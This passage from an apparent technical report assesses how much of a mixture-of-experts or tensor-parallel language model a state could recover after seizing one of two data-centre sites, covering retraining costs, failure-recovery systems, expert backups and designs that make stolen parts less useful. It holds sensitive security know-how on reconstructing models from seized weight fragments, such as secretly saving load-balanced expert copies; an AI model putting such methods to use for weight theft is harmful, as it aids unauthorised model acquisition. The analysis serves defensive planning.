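| New model | Full model | 65.1% | 73.4% | 58.7% | 61.7% |
| Reduced model | None | 72.8% | 81.8% | 67.1% | 70.0% |
| Reduced model | Full model | 75.7% | 83.2% | 69.3% | 73.5% |

The relevant row for a seized site is the one without a teacher. The retrained model in that row scored 8.3 points higher than the new model, even though the new model had a teacher. It also regained about nine tenths of the full model's scores on arithmetic and programming, so the stall that Qin saw at 1 billion tokens is evidently not permanent.

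Tang and colleagues had the full model, which a state would lack and which is needed both to merge experts and to choose what to keep. In a separate experiment, they reduced a 24-billion-weight model to 6 billion weights in nine ways and trained each version on 400 billion tokens. MMLU scores ranged only from 68.7% to 69.7% and GSM8K scores from 70.7% to 74.3%, and merging experts had no consistent advantage over deleting them. Programming scores varied more, from 48% to 55%. The choice of experts therefore seems to matter little after long training, but all nine methods used some measure of importance or similarity, and none started from a random subset.

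The choice matters more when training is short. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) built small ordinary models out of a large model's experts and trained them for about 4 billion tokens. Average accuracy was 58.1% with experts chosen partly for diversity, 53.5% with the most-used experts, and 45.4% with the original attention but random feed-forward weights. The experts therefore account for much of a fragment's value, even when its attention is complete.

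A state that seizes a site also has to cut the model in one step, which hurts performance more than cutting it in stages. In *SlimMoE*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) shrank Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE from 42 billion weights to 3.8 billion, training on 400 billion tokens in all. The smaller model scored 69.9% on GSM8K when they cut it in three stages with training in between, and 62.9% when they made the whole cut at once. If the original model is split across only two sites, a seizure is a much milder cut than the one in this study.

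That 3.8-billion-weight model is also useful evidence about slices because it has 16 of the original 32 heads in every layer, the number that one of two sites would hold. It has only 7% of each expert's neurons. After the full training, which included instruction-following training with a teacher model, it scored 78.5% on GSM8K, against 87.9% for the original. A model can evidently recover from losing half of the heads in every layer, at least when engineers choose the heads and a teacher model is available.

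Li, Liang and colleagues also compared thinning every expert with deleting whole experts, using the same measure of importance for both. With half of the expert weights left, the thinned model scored 63.8 and the model with fewer experts scored 53.4. Phi-3.5-MoE has only 16 experts per layer and uses two at a time, so losing whole experts damages it more than it would damage a model with 256. A slice of such a model might hold more useful experts than an expert subset does, although its attention would still be incomplete.

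The paper compares its 400 billion tokens with the 4 trillion that training from scratch would require. This is weaker evidence than a measured saving, because no one trained a new model of that size to see how many tokens it would need to match the retrained one.

### A worked comparison for DeepSeek-V3

Suppose a state holds one of two sites that ran DeepSeek-V3. It wants a model as good as a new one of the same shape would be after 500 billion tokens, the longest run from scratch in the Llama study. The comparison needs three assumptions:

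- A slice needs 50 billion tokens. Half of Meta's model took about 17 billion to match the accuracy of a new model after 500 billion, and tripling this allows for a cut that nobody chose.
- An expert subset needs 10 billion. This is a guess between the 100 million tokens that SlimWise used with the full model's help and the 120 billion that Tang and colleagues used after a much harsher cut.
- Results from small models apply to one with 671 billion weights.

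| | Slice | Expert subset |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at the site | 336 billion | 344 billion |
| Weights used per token | 18.5 billion | 37 billion |
| New model, 500 billion tokens | $5.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations |
| Repairing the fragment | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations | $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations |
| Training saved | 90% | 98% |

The expert subset saves a larger percentage of computing mainly because of the second assumption. If it also needed 50 billion tokens, both fragments would save 90%. The expert subset would still save about twice as much computing in absolute terms, because a new model of its shape uses twice as many weights per token. That new model would presumably also be better than a new model of the other fragment's shape.

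At this target, however, neither saving amounts to much time. Half of the 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's training run, working at the same speed, could train a new model of the subset's shape on 500 billion tokens in about four days, and one of the slice's shape in about two.

Retraining the fragment could save months only if the state wanted something close to the original model. Training a new model of the subset's shape on as many tokens as the original, 14.8 trillion, would occupy the site for almost four months. If the fragment's head start stayed fixed at 490 billion tokens, it would save 3% of that time, or four days. The saving would be almost four months if it stayed at 98%.

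The Llama results suggest that the head start grows with further training. After 500 billion tokens, half of Meta's model was 5.2 points ahead of the new model, which had gained only 1.7 points from its last doubling of training tokens. At that pace, the new model would need about three more doublings, to a total of 4 trillion tokens, to reach the half's score. Retraining the half would then have taken 88% fewer tokens. This estimate is extrapolated from a single series of runs, on multiple-choice tests, with a half selected by FLAP.

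## What operators do when hardware holding part of a model fails

Chips fail often in large clusters, and a failure can leave a company serving a model with a part missing. The company's response is evidence of how much loss it thinks a model can tolerate. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with TARRAGON* (Zhang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a service running on 40 servers has about an 18% chance of having at least one down at any given time.

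Operators have much stricter standards than a state that held only a fragment of the model would. Their customers expect the full model, and they usually have all the weights in storage, so a complete repair takes seconds or minutes. The state couldn't reload the missing weights and might accept far worse answers. An operator's decision to keep running with a part missing is fairly good evidence that the loss is minor, but a decision to stop for repairs is weak evidence of how bad the damaged model would have been.

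### ReviveMoE's options

Li and colleagues designed ReviveMoE to handle the failure of a single chip. When a chip stops sending its regular signal, the system pauses, moves the chip's requests elsewhere and checks which weights it held. If those weights include routed experts, the operator has up to three options.

The easiest option is to use spare copies of the lost experts. If every lost expert has a copy on another chip, the software only has to update its record of where the experts are. If some lost experts have no copy and the service runs attention and experts on separate chips, one of the attention chips can discard its attention weights, which other chips also have, and load the lost experts from disk. Operators can also mask the lost experts, which means the model stops routing tokens to them.

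In tests with DeepSeek-V3 on 80 chips, restarting the whole service took 83 seconds. Using spare copies or masking took about 10 seconds, and switching a chip's role took about 53 seconds, most of it spent loading weights. Li and colleagues also suggest combining masking with role switching, so the service runs on an incomplete set of experts while the missing ones load in the background.

They accept masking up to about 1/32 of the experts, or eight of the 256 in each layer, which lowered the average benchmark score by at most 0.4 points. Masking the most-used 1/16 lowered it by 0.8 points, which they no longer treat as negligible. A site with half the experts lacks 128 per layer, 16 times their limit. But the limit reflects what a cloud company wants to offer its customers, and DeepSeek-V3 kept most of its multiple-choice score with many more experts masked.

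In ReviveMoE, Li and colleagues describe a Huawei service that uses tensor parallelism for the ordinary feed-forward parts of DeepSeek-V3's first three layers. These weights are split across groups of four chips, and several such groups each hold a full copy. If a chip fails and its slice cannot be recovered, the service sends that group's tokens to the healthy groups. The service does not split attention across chips. Li and colleagues say one advantage of this is that a failure leaves no unusable slices of attention weights on the surviving chips.

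Those three feed-forward parts have about 1.2 billion weights, so a missing slice is about 0.3 billion, while 1/32 of the routed experts is about 20 billion. ReviveMoE can run without those 20 billion expert weights but not without the 0.3 billion in a slice. This doesn't prove that losing the slice would do more harm. Sending tokens to a complete group only slows the system somewhat, so Li and colleagues had no reason to test an incomplete one.

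### Systems that restore every expert

Other designers of expert-parallel systems don't accept even small losses. In *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system built on the open-source programs SGLang, which runs language models, and Mooncake, which handles communication between chips. (A "rank" is one process in the group, normally with one chip.) Their system resumes service only when every expert is available on at least one working chip. They argue that otherwise the service is "no longer executing the intended model."

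The system restores each lost expert from the fastest source available: a copy already on the chip that needs it, then a copy on another chip, then a backup in the servers' main memory. Recovering from the loss of one chip took 11 seconds, and adding the repaired chip back took another 8. A full restart took 348 seconds.

If a chip doesn't respond within a second, the others skip it and finish the computation without its experts. The system then reports the requests in progress as failed, and users have to send them again. The software could evidently keep running with experts missing, but its designers chose not to use the results.

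LMSYS's *Elastic EP in SGLang* (2026) describes a test of the same approach on DeepSeek-V3.2, which ran on 32 chips with 256 spare experts per layer. After the testers stopped the processes on 16 of the chips, service resumed in 6.2 seconds. The remaining 16 ran the complete model at 2,825 tokens per second, about half the 5,552 that the system produced after losing only one chip.

That result depended on the spare copies and probably also on the backups. Killing a process on a chip doesn't erase the server's main memory, so the surviving chips could presumably still fetch backups from servers whose chip processes had been killed. If the link between two sites went down, each site would lose access to the other's backups as well as its chips. Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues both exclude network failures that split a cluster in two, the kind of failure most like a seizure.

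Tarragon, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, keeps idle copies of experts, called shadow experts, in spare chip memory. An expert's output depends only on its weights and the vector it receives, so sending the same vector to the shadow gives the same result. In tests with Mixtral-8x7B, this cut the interruption after losing a chip that held experts from about 64 seconds to 0.3 seconds. The system sets up a replacement in the background.

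Some operators replace whole groups of chips. In a system described by Anyscale, a company that sells software for running AI models, one failure takes the affected group out of service until the software rebuilds it, while other groups keep running. Operators can tolerate the outage partly because they keep chips in reserve. According to *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026), production services routinely set aside spare capacity to cover the minutes that recovery takes.

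### Tensor-parallel systems

Under tensor parallelism, one failed chip normally stops its whole group, as *LUMEN* (2026) and *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) describe. Three systems covered below let the surviving chips continue by dividing the complete model among them again, so none runs with a slice missing.

*AnchorTP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restores service after a chip fails by moving as few weights as possible. Suppose four chips each hold 256 rows of a matrix with 1,024 rows, and one chip fails. The other three then need about 341 rows each. They keep most of the rows they have, pass some to one another and load only the 256 lost rows from main memory. When one of the four chips running Qwen3-30B-A3B failed, service resumed in about 4.5 seconds, compared with 48 seconds when the surviving chips had to reload everything. A standard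 system with a fixed number of chips stopped working.

*FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lets each surviving chip keep its neurons and add a share of the lost ones, in any order. When Llama-3.1-70B lost one of eight chips, restoring the weights and the stored data for unfinished requests took 0.12 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for a method that recomputed that data and reloaded more weights. FailSafe can run this model on as few as three chips and Mixtral-8x22B on as few as five. With fewer chips, the complete model doesn't fit in memory and can't run.

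Arfeen and colleagues apply the same idea to data-parallel training. Operators usually respond to a failed chip by dropping the whole copy of the model it belongs to. With 64 chips in each tensor-parallel group, the failure of 0.1% of the chips can make about 6% of a cluster unavailable. Under their method, nonuniform tensor parallelism, the damaged group divides its share of the model among its remaining chips and processes less data per step. The job still has to restart after a failure, but the group then has all its heads and neurons again.

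Operators would therefore rather idle dozens of healthy chips than train with 1/64 of the heads and neurons missing. None of these systems' designers tested how accurate a model is with such a gap, so this preference isn't evidence that even a small gap ruins a model. Because they could restore the missing weights, the designers measured speed and recovery time instead.

The closest evidence on whether a slice of a model would work on its own comes from small devices on unreliable networks. *HALO* (2026) spreads a model over several devices and continues when the outputs of some neuron groups are lost in transit. With 5% of packets lost and neuron groups assigned to devices at random, LLaMA2's accuracy on ARC-Easy fell by about 4.6%. HALO's method, which protects the most important outputs, avoided most such drops in accuracy. But a lost packet affects one computation, and the next packet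 may arrive intact. The result doesn't show that a slice would work on its own, because a slice always lacks the same half of every layer.

### Spare copies of busy experts

Operators keep spare copies of experts mainly for speed. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) explains that uneven routing gives some chips more work than others. With a second copy of a popular expert, two chips can share its tokens. Li and colleagues point out that these copies protect only partly against failures, because a rarely used expert may have no spare.

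If the two copies are at different sites, each site has more than its nominal share of the model. Suppose a layer has 256 routed experts, divided equally between two sites, and the operator adds one spare copy of each of the 32 busiest. If the software places the spares at random, a site has a 50% chance of holding any expert without a spare and a 75% chance of holding one with a spare. The expected number of different experts at the site is

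$$224 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 32 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 136$$

That is only eight more than without spares. But if those 32 experts receive a quarter of the router's picks, the site holds a copy of, on average, 4.5 of the eight experts picked for a token, instead of 4. If the software always puts the spare and the original at different sites, so that fewer tokens cross the link, the average is 5.

The last column of the table adds a complete backup in main memory. Each site holds half of the backup, placed independently of the copies on the chips.

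| Spare copies per layer | Where the spares are | Different experts on one site's chips | Original picks present, out of 8 | Different experts, including backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 128 (50%) | 4 | 192 (75%) |
| 32, of the busiest experts | Random | 136 (53%) | 4.5 | 196 (77%) |
| 32, of the busiest experts | Opposite site from the original | 144 (56%) | 5 | 200 (78%) |
| 256, one of each expert | Random | 192 (75%) | 6 | 224 (88%) |
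| 256, one of each expert | Opposite site from the original | 256 (100%) | 8 | 256 (100%) |

A few spares barely change the number of experts at a site, but they may matter more than their number suggests. The software picks them by how much the service's customers use them, so they probably help with the tasks those customers bring most often. How much they help is uncertain, because removal tests by Li and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues gave conflicting results on the value of the busiest experts.

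Backups can matter more than spares to how much of a model one site holds. In Sun and colleagues' test with DeepSeek-V3, each of four servers had 167.5 GB of weights in main memory. The total, 670 GB, is the whole model at one byte per weight. If two of those servers were abroad, the host state would get half of the backup along with whatever was on the chips. An engineer guarding against the loss of a server would sensibly keep each expert's backup on a different server from its working copy. If that server were also at a different site, each site would have every expert.

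Load balancing can also expose the experts over time. vLLM, another open-source program for running models, redistributes experts when an operator adds or removes chips (vLLM, 2026). According to its documentation, its load balancer, when switched on, rearranges the experts every 3,000 steps and adds no spares by default. With sites 1,000 kilometres apart and about 0.6 seconds per token, that would be every half hour. Experts from the home site could then pass through the foreign site repeatedly. Because the weights don't change between model updates, a host state that had secretly saved these copies before the seizure could eventually have most or all of the experts.

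A developer can keep either site from holding every expert by balancing the load separately at each site and backing up only that site's own experts there. The model would run somewhat slower, because tokens would still have to cross the link to reach busy experts at the other site. The developer would also have to give up the convenience of a full backup, which takes up little space. Each server in Zhang and colleagues' tests had 3 TB of main memory, enough for four copies of DeepSeek-V3.

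If each site backs up only its own share of the weights, it can recover when one of its chips fails, because it has a second copy of everything that chip held. But it can't keep serving the full model if the other site drops out. To do that, it would need all the weights, and a state that seized the site would then have the whole model.

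## Models trained so that their parts depend less on one another

Developers trained most of the models in the earlier experiments without considering how well one part would work alone. Some newer designs make the parts depend less on one another, usually to save memory or to speed the model up. A few others make them depend more on one another, so that a stolen part is worth as little as possible. Developers can therefore partly decide how much a part can do alone.

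### Experts grouped by subject

In a standard mixture-of-experts model, the tokens of a single text together use most of the experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that the tokens a standard model sends to the same experts form groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Every text contains these, so a model that only has to answer questions about law still needs nearly every kind of expert.

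They designed their own model, also called EMO, to use a limited pool of experts for each document. During training, the software averages the router's probabilities $p_t$ over all $T$ tokens of a document and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

The router must then choose the experts for every token in the document from the pool $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody labels the documents by subject, but most stay on one subject, so experts that often share a pool learn from related texts.

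A small trial model trained with pools of 32 experts worked worse with any other number, including the full set. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore drew a new pool size for each document, from eight experts to the full set. They also had to change the penalty for uneven use of experts. Developers often calculate this penalty over a few documents at a time, which pushes each document's tokens to spread over many experts and so conflicts with keeping them within a pool. Calculating it over many more documents removed most of the conflict, because different documents could then use different experts.

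The final EMO has 14 billion weights, of which each token uses 1 billion. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase, and trained a standard model of the same shape on the same data. The two complete models score similarly. EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU and the standard model 42.4%, while the standard model scored higher on GSM8K (13.9% against 12.0%) and on a set of tests with written answers (59.7% against 57.9%).

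They then kept only some of the experts, chosen separately for each of 16 subject areas of MMLU:

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | Retained score | EMO, GSM8K | EMO, GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8% | 100% | 12.0% | 27.8% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 98% | 11.0% | 27.1% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 92% | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 84% | 12.2% | 28.3% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 62% | 6.9% | 23.3% |

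EMO lost about 1 point when it kept a quarter of its experts and 3 points when it kept an eighth. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points, for retained scores of roughly 40% and 15%. Fine-tuning didn't close the gap. When asked how much longer one boy slept than another, the standard model with eight experts repeated the number 2005 more than 160 times, while EMO with eight experts reached the right answer in six short sentences.

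EASY-EP, the method that Dong and colleagues used to halve DeepSeek-R1, helped the standard model while many experts remained, but the score still dropped steeply as more were removed. EMO performed about the same whether its experts were chosen by EASY-EP or by the router's average probabilities, and a single worked example was often enough to choose them. ModuleFormer (2023), an earlier design with the same aim, did no better than a standard model when Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it.

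### Half of EMO at one site

Those scores are all for deliberately chosen experts. When Wang, Bhagia and Min kept random experts instead, the scores fell quickly to the level of guessing as the number of experts shrank. If the developer had assigned EMO's experts to two sites at random, a state that seized one site would hold a random set. Of the 32 best experts for a given subject, it would have 16 on average in each layer, and usually between 11 and 21. Keeping only the best 16 lowered EMO's score by only 3 points, but the site would have a random half of the best 32, along with a random half of the less relevant experts. Nobody appears to have published scores comparing a random half of EMO with a random half of the standard model at the same size.

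However, the developer might not assign the experts at random. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model split between two sites, nearly every token has to cross the link in nearly every layer. In a model like EMO, one site could process a whole document if it held all the experts in that document's pool. A developer who wanted to reduce traffic would therefore store related experts together, and each site would then have something close to a complete model for some subjects instead of a poor general model.

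The same property could help a developer limit the damage. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off the experts for subjects that are open to misuse, such as parts of biomedicine. A developer with two sites could keep those experts at home and put the ones for film reviews and sports news abroad. How well this works would depend on how cleanly the subjects separate. In the standard model, most pairs of subjects used very similar experts, and the cosine similarity between their patterns of use was above 0.6. In EMO it was usually below 0.4, but mainly in the later layers. The early layers showed little division by subject, so their experts would matter for every subject.

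With a well-chosen group of 32 or 8 experts, EMO matched or beat models of those sizes trained from scratch on the same 130 billion tokens when the MMLU questions had a clear subject. It did worse than those models on questions that fit no particular subject. A state that wanted a general assistant would get less from such a group than a state that wanted help with one field.

A developer could also add some of this structure late in training. Wang, Bhagia and Min took the standard model, already trained on 1 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more using document pools. With 32 experts it scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO and roughly 32% for the standard model. With 16 experts it scored 35.4%, compared with 39.9% for EMO. About 5% more training therefore produced more than half of EMO's improvement over the standard model.

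### The contrast with DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 kept about 91% of its MMLU score with every second expert masked, while the standard model collapsed, most likely because a smaller share of its experts was left. The losses of 10 and 15 points occurred with a quarter and an eighth of the experts remaining, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had half. If a token normally uses eight experts, a random half contains four of them on average and a random quarter contains two. In tests by Dong and colleagues, DeepSeek's models also broke down with a random quarter of their experts.

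The decline may be steeper between half the experts and a quarter of them because of what the experts specialise in. If a standard model has several experts for each kind of word, half of them may still cover every kind, while a quarter leaves gaps. This is a guess, which someone could test by removing experts from one model in small steps and recording which kinds of token it gets wrong.

Size could also explain some of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 has almost 50 times as many weights as the standard model and uses 37 times as many per token, including much larger attention layers and shared experts, which masking leaves in place.

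Wang, Bhagia and Min chose the standard model's experts to suit each subject, while Li and colleagues masked DeepSeek-V3's by number, so the selection method should have favored the standard model. The performance of smaller models also fell far more than DeepSeek-V3's when they lost a random half of their experts, so DeepSeek-V3's small loss is the unusual result. Separating the effect of size from that of DeepSeek's training or a lucky mask would require a test that applies the same mask to a small and a large model trained with the same method.

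### Experts trained apart

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates the experts more completely. It divides the training data by subject in advance, trains an expert on each part separately and then combines the experts into one model. One purpose is to let an organisation contribute an expert without handing over the data behind it, and have that expert left out if the organisation later withdraws.

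Each expert learns without the others, so removing one should do little harm outside its own subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min point out that this makes small sets of experts usable alone but limits the complete model, because someone has to fix the subjects beforehand and the experts can't learn a better way to divide the work. They also mention that much of the training data has no clear subject label. A site that held one of these experts and the common parts would have roughly the model that the expert's contributor trained.

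FoMoE, the design by Sani and colleagues for training across data centres, may have a similar effect as a side effect of how it trains. Tokens never leave their site during training, so under fixed placement a site's experts learn to work only with one another and with the common parts. The fragment at that site has therefore run as a complete model throughout training, and a state that seized it would not have to mask anything or wait for the router to adapt. This is an inference from the design, since Sani and colleagues did not set out to test one site alone, but it means that the most practical way of training an expert model across a border is probably also one of the least protective.

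### Sync-Point Drop

Designers of tensor-parallel systems have a different reason to make the parts more independent. The model runs faster when the parts exchange partial sums less often or later.

Kim, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *SPD*, removed the exchange after attention from some layers, a method they call Sync-Point Drop. Let $X$ be the residual stream at the start of a layer and $Y_i$ the partial sum that chip $i$ computes in attention. Normally every chip's neurons read $X + \sum_j Y_j$. Without the exchange, the neurons on chip $i$ read only

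$$X + Y_i$$

and produce a partial sum $Z_i$. The chips then exchange everything at the end of the layer, so that all of them continue from $X + \sum_j Y_j + \sum_j Z_j$. No attention output is lost for good. It only arrives too late for the other chips' neurons in the same layer.

On eight chips, about 75% of the layers in LLaMA2-70B could do without the exchange with almost no loss of quality, as could 84% of those in OPT-66B, an older model from Meta. Without any retraining, removing 70% of LLaMA2-70B's exchanges after attention lowered average accuracy by 0.94 points. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, only 44% of the layers could do without the exchange with so little loss.

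For the sensitive layers, Kim and colleagues trained each layer separately to reproduce the output of the original. They trained on 128 samples of 2,048 tokens, repeated ten times, for a total of about 2.6 million tokens. With the exchange removed from every layer of LLaMA2-13B, this training raised average accuracy by 28 points. The model must have lost at least about that much before the training, even though each chip still received all the missing results before the next layer began. Most OPT models lost at most 1.3 points when every exchange after attention was removed, without any training, so the damage depends on the model as well as on which exchanges are removed.

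One or two layers in the smaller models needed a further change. Kim and colleagues put heads with different attention patterns on the same chip, which recovered another 2 to 3 points after training. A slice would probably also work better if its heads covered a wide range of functions, though a developer could just as easily group heads with similar functions.

### Partly shared residual streams

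CAAT-Net, the design in *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations*, keeps every exchange between chips but makes each one smaller. The chips add together their contributions to only some of the numbers in the residual stream. For the rest, called private channels, each chip keeps a version containing only its own contributions, so the residual streams on different chips are never identical.

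Existing models can't run this way without being adapted, so the designers trained new ones from scratch. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on 90 billion tokens and a 1.1-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens, both with half of the channels private and eight chips. Neither was clearly worse than a standard model with the same training. The larger one scored 43.7% on HellaSwag, against 43.2% for its standard counterpart, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 13.4, against 13.5.

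The limits appeared in much smaller models, with 130 million weights. Sharing 30% of the channels gave the same loss as sharing all of them. Sharing 10% gave a slightly worse loss, 2.07 against 2.03, and the loss rose faster as the model was divided among more chips. The private numbers were still useful despite being incomplete, because discarding a random 90% of the numbers before the exchange instead gave a loss of 3.37.

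A fragment of such a model should start with a smaller error than an ordinary slice. Suppose two sites share half of the channels, and all the channels carry values of similar size. In the private half, the site has every term that its own stream normally contains. In the shared half it lacks half of the terms. By the same geometry that gave a cosine of 0.71 for an ordinary slice, one layer's update would then have a cosine of

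$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.87$$

with the correct one. The designers did not run one chip's part alone. They do note that a model trained on two chips can't simply move to one, because that chip would have to keep both versions of the stream. Their suggested remedy is to fine-tune the model until all the channels are shared again.

### Parallel Track Transformers

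Wang, Du and colleagues built a Parallel Track Transformer by dividing a model into eight thinner transformers, called tracks, each with an eighth of the heads. The tracks run side by side and add up their results only after every two, four or eight layers. A 48-layer model then needs 24, 12 or 6 exchanges per token instead of 96.

They trained models of three sizes from scratch, the smallest on 800 billion tokens and the others on 400 billion, along with standard models for comparison.

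| Weights | Test | Standard model | Exchange every 2 layers | Every 4 layers | Every 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | MMLU | 56.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% | 36.0% |
| 6 billion | GSM8K | 31.7% | 34.6% | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| 13 billion | MMLU | 58.3% | 57.6% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
| 13 billion | GSM8K | 37.4% | 38.1% | 36.9% | 38.4% |
| 30 billion | MMLU | 63.0% | 64.6% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| 30 billion | GSM8K | 52.3% | 54.8% | 53.8% | 48.8% |

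The two larger models lost at most 3.5 points on any test. The smallest kept only about 35% of its MMLU ability with an exchange every eight layers. Its scores on easier tests such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag didn't fall, so the drop may be partly because it had trouble with the format of the MMLU answers, which it had to write out.

This design matters when the tracks are far apart. Over 1,000 kilometres, each exchange takes 5 milliseconds, so 96 exchanges add 0.48 seconds to every token, while six add 0.03 seconds, which a user would barely notice. A developer could put four tracks in each of two countries and still run a usable chatbot. Apple has used a version with experts inside each track for its own cloud service, but is not known to have run it between distant sites.

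The same change would help a state that seized four of the tracks. Those tracks would lose half of the sum six times, while an ordinary slice loses it 96 times. The crude formula for how errors build up across layers puts the cosine between the fragment's final residual stream and the correct one at 0.46 after six exchanges and 0.21 after 96. That estimate treats eight layers as a single step whose output is exactly as wrong as its input, so comparing the two numbers is more informative than either one alone. The comparison suggests that whatever makes tensor parallelism practical across a border also makes each side less dependent on the other.

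### Delayed tensor parallelism

Kog, a company that makes software for running language models quickly, keeps all the exchanges but doesn't wait for them. In its delayed tensor parallelism, each chip adds its own partial sum to the residual stream at once and adds the other chips' sums when they arrive, one or more steps later. A step here is one attention part or one feed-forward part. With a delay of one step, chip $l$ updates its stream after step $n$ as follows:

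$$X_l \leftarrow X_l + o_l^{\,n} + \sum_{j \neq l} o_j^{\,n-1}$$

where $o_j^{\,n}$ is the partial sum of chip $j$ at step $n$. Each chip therefore has the complete results of every earlier step and only its own share of the latest one.

According to Kog's *Delayed Tensor Parallelism for Faster Transformer Inference* (2026), models trained from scratch this way come very close to standard ones. Kog has since released *laneformer 2b it*, a model with 2 billion weights that generates 3,000 tokens per second on eight chips. Kog also tried training a model whose chips never exchanged anything between layers, and reports that this "heavily degrades performance", though the summary gives no scores. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to training slices to work without one another.

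De Reynal measured the effect of switching an existing model to a one-step delay. He split each of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Danube3-500M, across four simulated chips and trained it with the original model as its teacher.

| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Qwen3-0.6B | Danube3-500M |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| One-step delay, standard cut, before training | 1,666 | 1,506 |
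| Standard cut, after 16 million tokens | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Random cuts, after 16 million tokens | 18.3 | 17.3 |
| Optimised cut, after 16 million tokens | 17.0 | 16.1 |

In this September 2026 test, the standard cut did no better than the average of eight random cuts. It did slightly worse for Qwen3, though the test text was too short for the difference to be strong evidence.

Each chip received the newest results of the other three one step late. Before training, this delay alone raised perplexity enough to ruin the model. Training quickly repaired the damage, and after 164 million tokens, Qwen3 with the standard cut was down to a perplexity of 15.3. Across 17 different cuts, the damage before training didn't predict the quality after it. De Reynal's explanation is that a few large disruptions cause most of the initial damage and training soon fixes them.

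De Reynal's optimised cut puts each neuron on the same chip as the heads whose output it depends on most. With this cut, training reached any given quality in about half to two thirds of the steps the standard cut needed. Nearly all the gain came from moving neurons, and moving heads alone gave no measurable gain. A second cut, which separated neurons from the heads they rely on, gave the worst results after training. Reordering heads and neurons doesn't change the complete model, so a developer could use this second cut to make a seized slice harder to repair, with no drawback for itself. However, the effect was modest in these tests, and de Reynal didn't try the cut on a slice that receives nothing.

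He also found that in the third layer of Qwen3-0.6B (layer 2, counting from zero), six neurons write values of about 7,000 into a single position of the residual stream at punctuation and similar tokens. Later attention heads rely on such values in the same way as those from super weights and super experts. Two attention heads in one group drive these six neurons almost entirely. A site could therefore hold all six neurons and still not get the large values if those two heads were at the other site.

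### From devices that exchange less to one that receives nothing

| Design | What a chip lacks while it computes | Training to adapt | Loss for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sync-Point Drop | The other chips' attention output, until the end of the layer | None for most layers of a large model; about 2.6 million tokens for each sensitive layer | 0.94 points for LLaMA2-70B with 70% of layers changed |
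| CAAT-Net | The other chips' contributions to half of the residual stream | From scratch | Little or none |
| Parallel Track Transformers | Everything the other tracks have computed in the last two to eight layers | From scratch | Up to 3.5 points for the larger models, 20 for the smallest |
| Delayed tensor parallelism | The other chips' latest partial sum | From scratch, or 164 million tokens for a small model | Perplexity of 15.3 instead of 12.8 for Qwen3-0.6B |

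In all four designs, the chips still receive one another's results, either late or in part. The scores measure all the chips working together, using every head and neuron. A slice at a seized site has half of the weights and receives nothing from the rest of the model. The scores are therefore upper limits on how well a slice of a similar model could do with similar training, and the slice would probably do much worse.

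Results from models without this training are a better guide to how an ordinary slice would perform. A one-step delay raised the perplexity of two small models more than a hundredfold, and LLaMA2-13B lost at least 28 points when the exchange after attention was dropped. An ordinary slice of one of these models would also lack the other slices' outputs at every later step. LLaMA2-70B and OPT-66B did much better when attention outputs reached their chips late, so a very large model may not fail as badly as a small one. But in those tests the late outputs always arrived before the next layer.

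### Designs that make a part useless alone

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) aims to protect a model that runs partly on a machine its owner doesn't trust. Any weight matrix $W$ equals a sum of simple matrices, ordered by how strongly they can affect the output:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The owner keeps the first few terms on a secure machine and puts the rest on the untrusted one. Each machine multiplies its part by the input, and the two results add up to the exact product, so the complete model loses no accuracy. The untrusted machine does most of the computation but lacks the most influential part of each protected matrix. The protocol also disguises the values that the machines exchange, because someone who saw enough of them could otherwise work out the hidden terms.

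Refael, Hakim and colleagues intended their scheme for phones and other local devices working with a secure server. Between two distant data centres, it would need even more exchanges than tensor parallelism, because it splits individual neurons. The security guarantee covers only attempts to deduce the hidden terms, not retraining the exposed part until it works without them. A state with a data centre could do far more retraining than someone who had stolen a phone.

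Pluralis Research, a company that works on training models over the internet, takes another approach in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2025). Each participant holds some of the layers, and the system regularly changes the coordinates in which neighbouring participants pass vectors to each other. One side multiplies its output by a random invertible matrix $T$ and the other multiplies its input weights by $T^{-1}$, so the complete model still computes the same thing. But layers copied before a change don't fit layers copied after it. Pluralis tested this on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. Perplexity barely changed after 10,000 changes of coordinates, and fine-tuning mismatched pieces to work together took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch.

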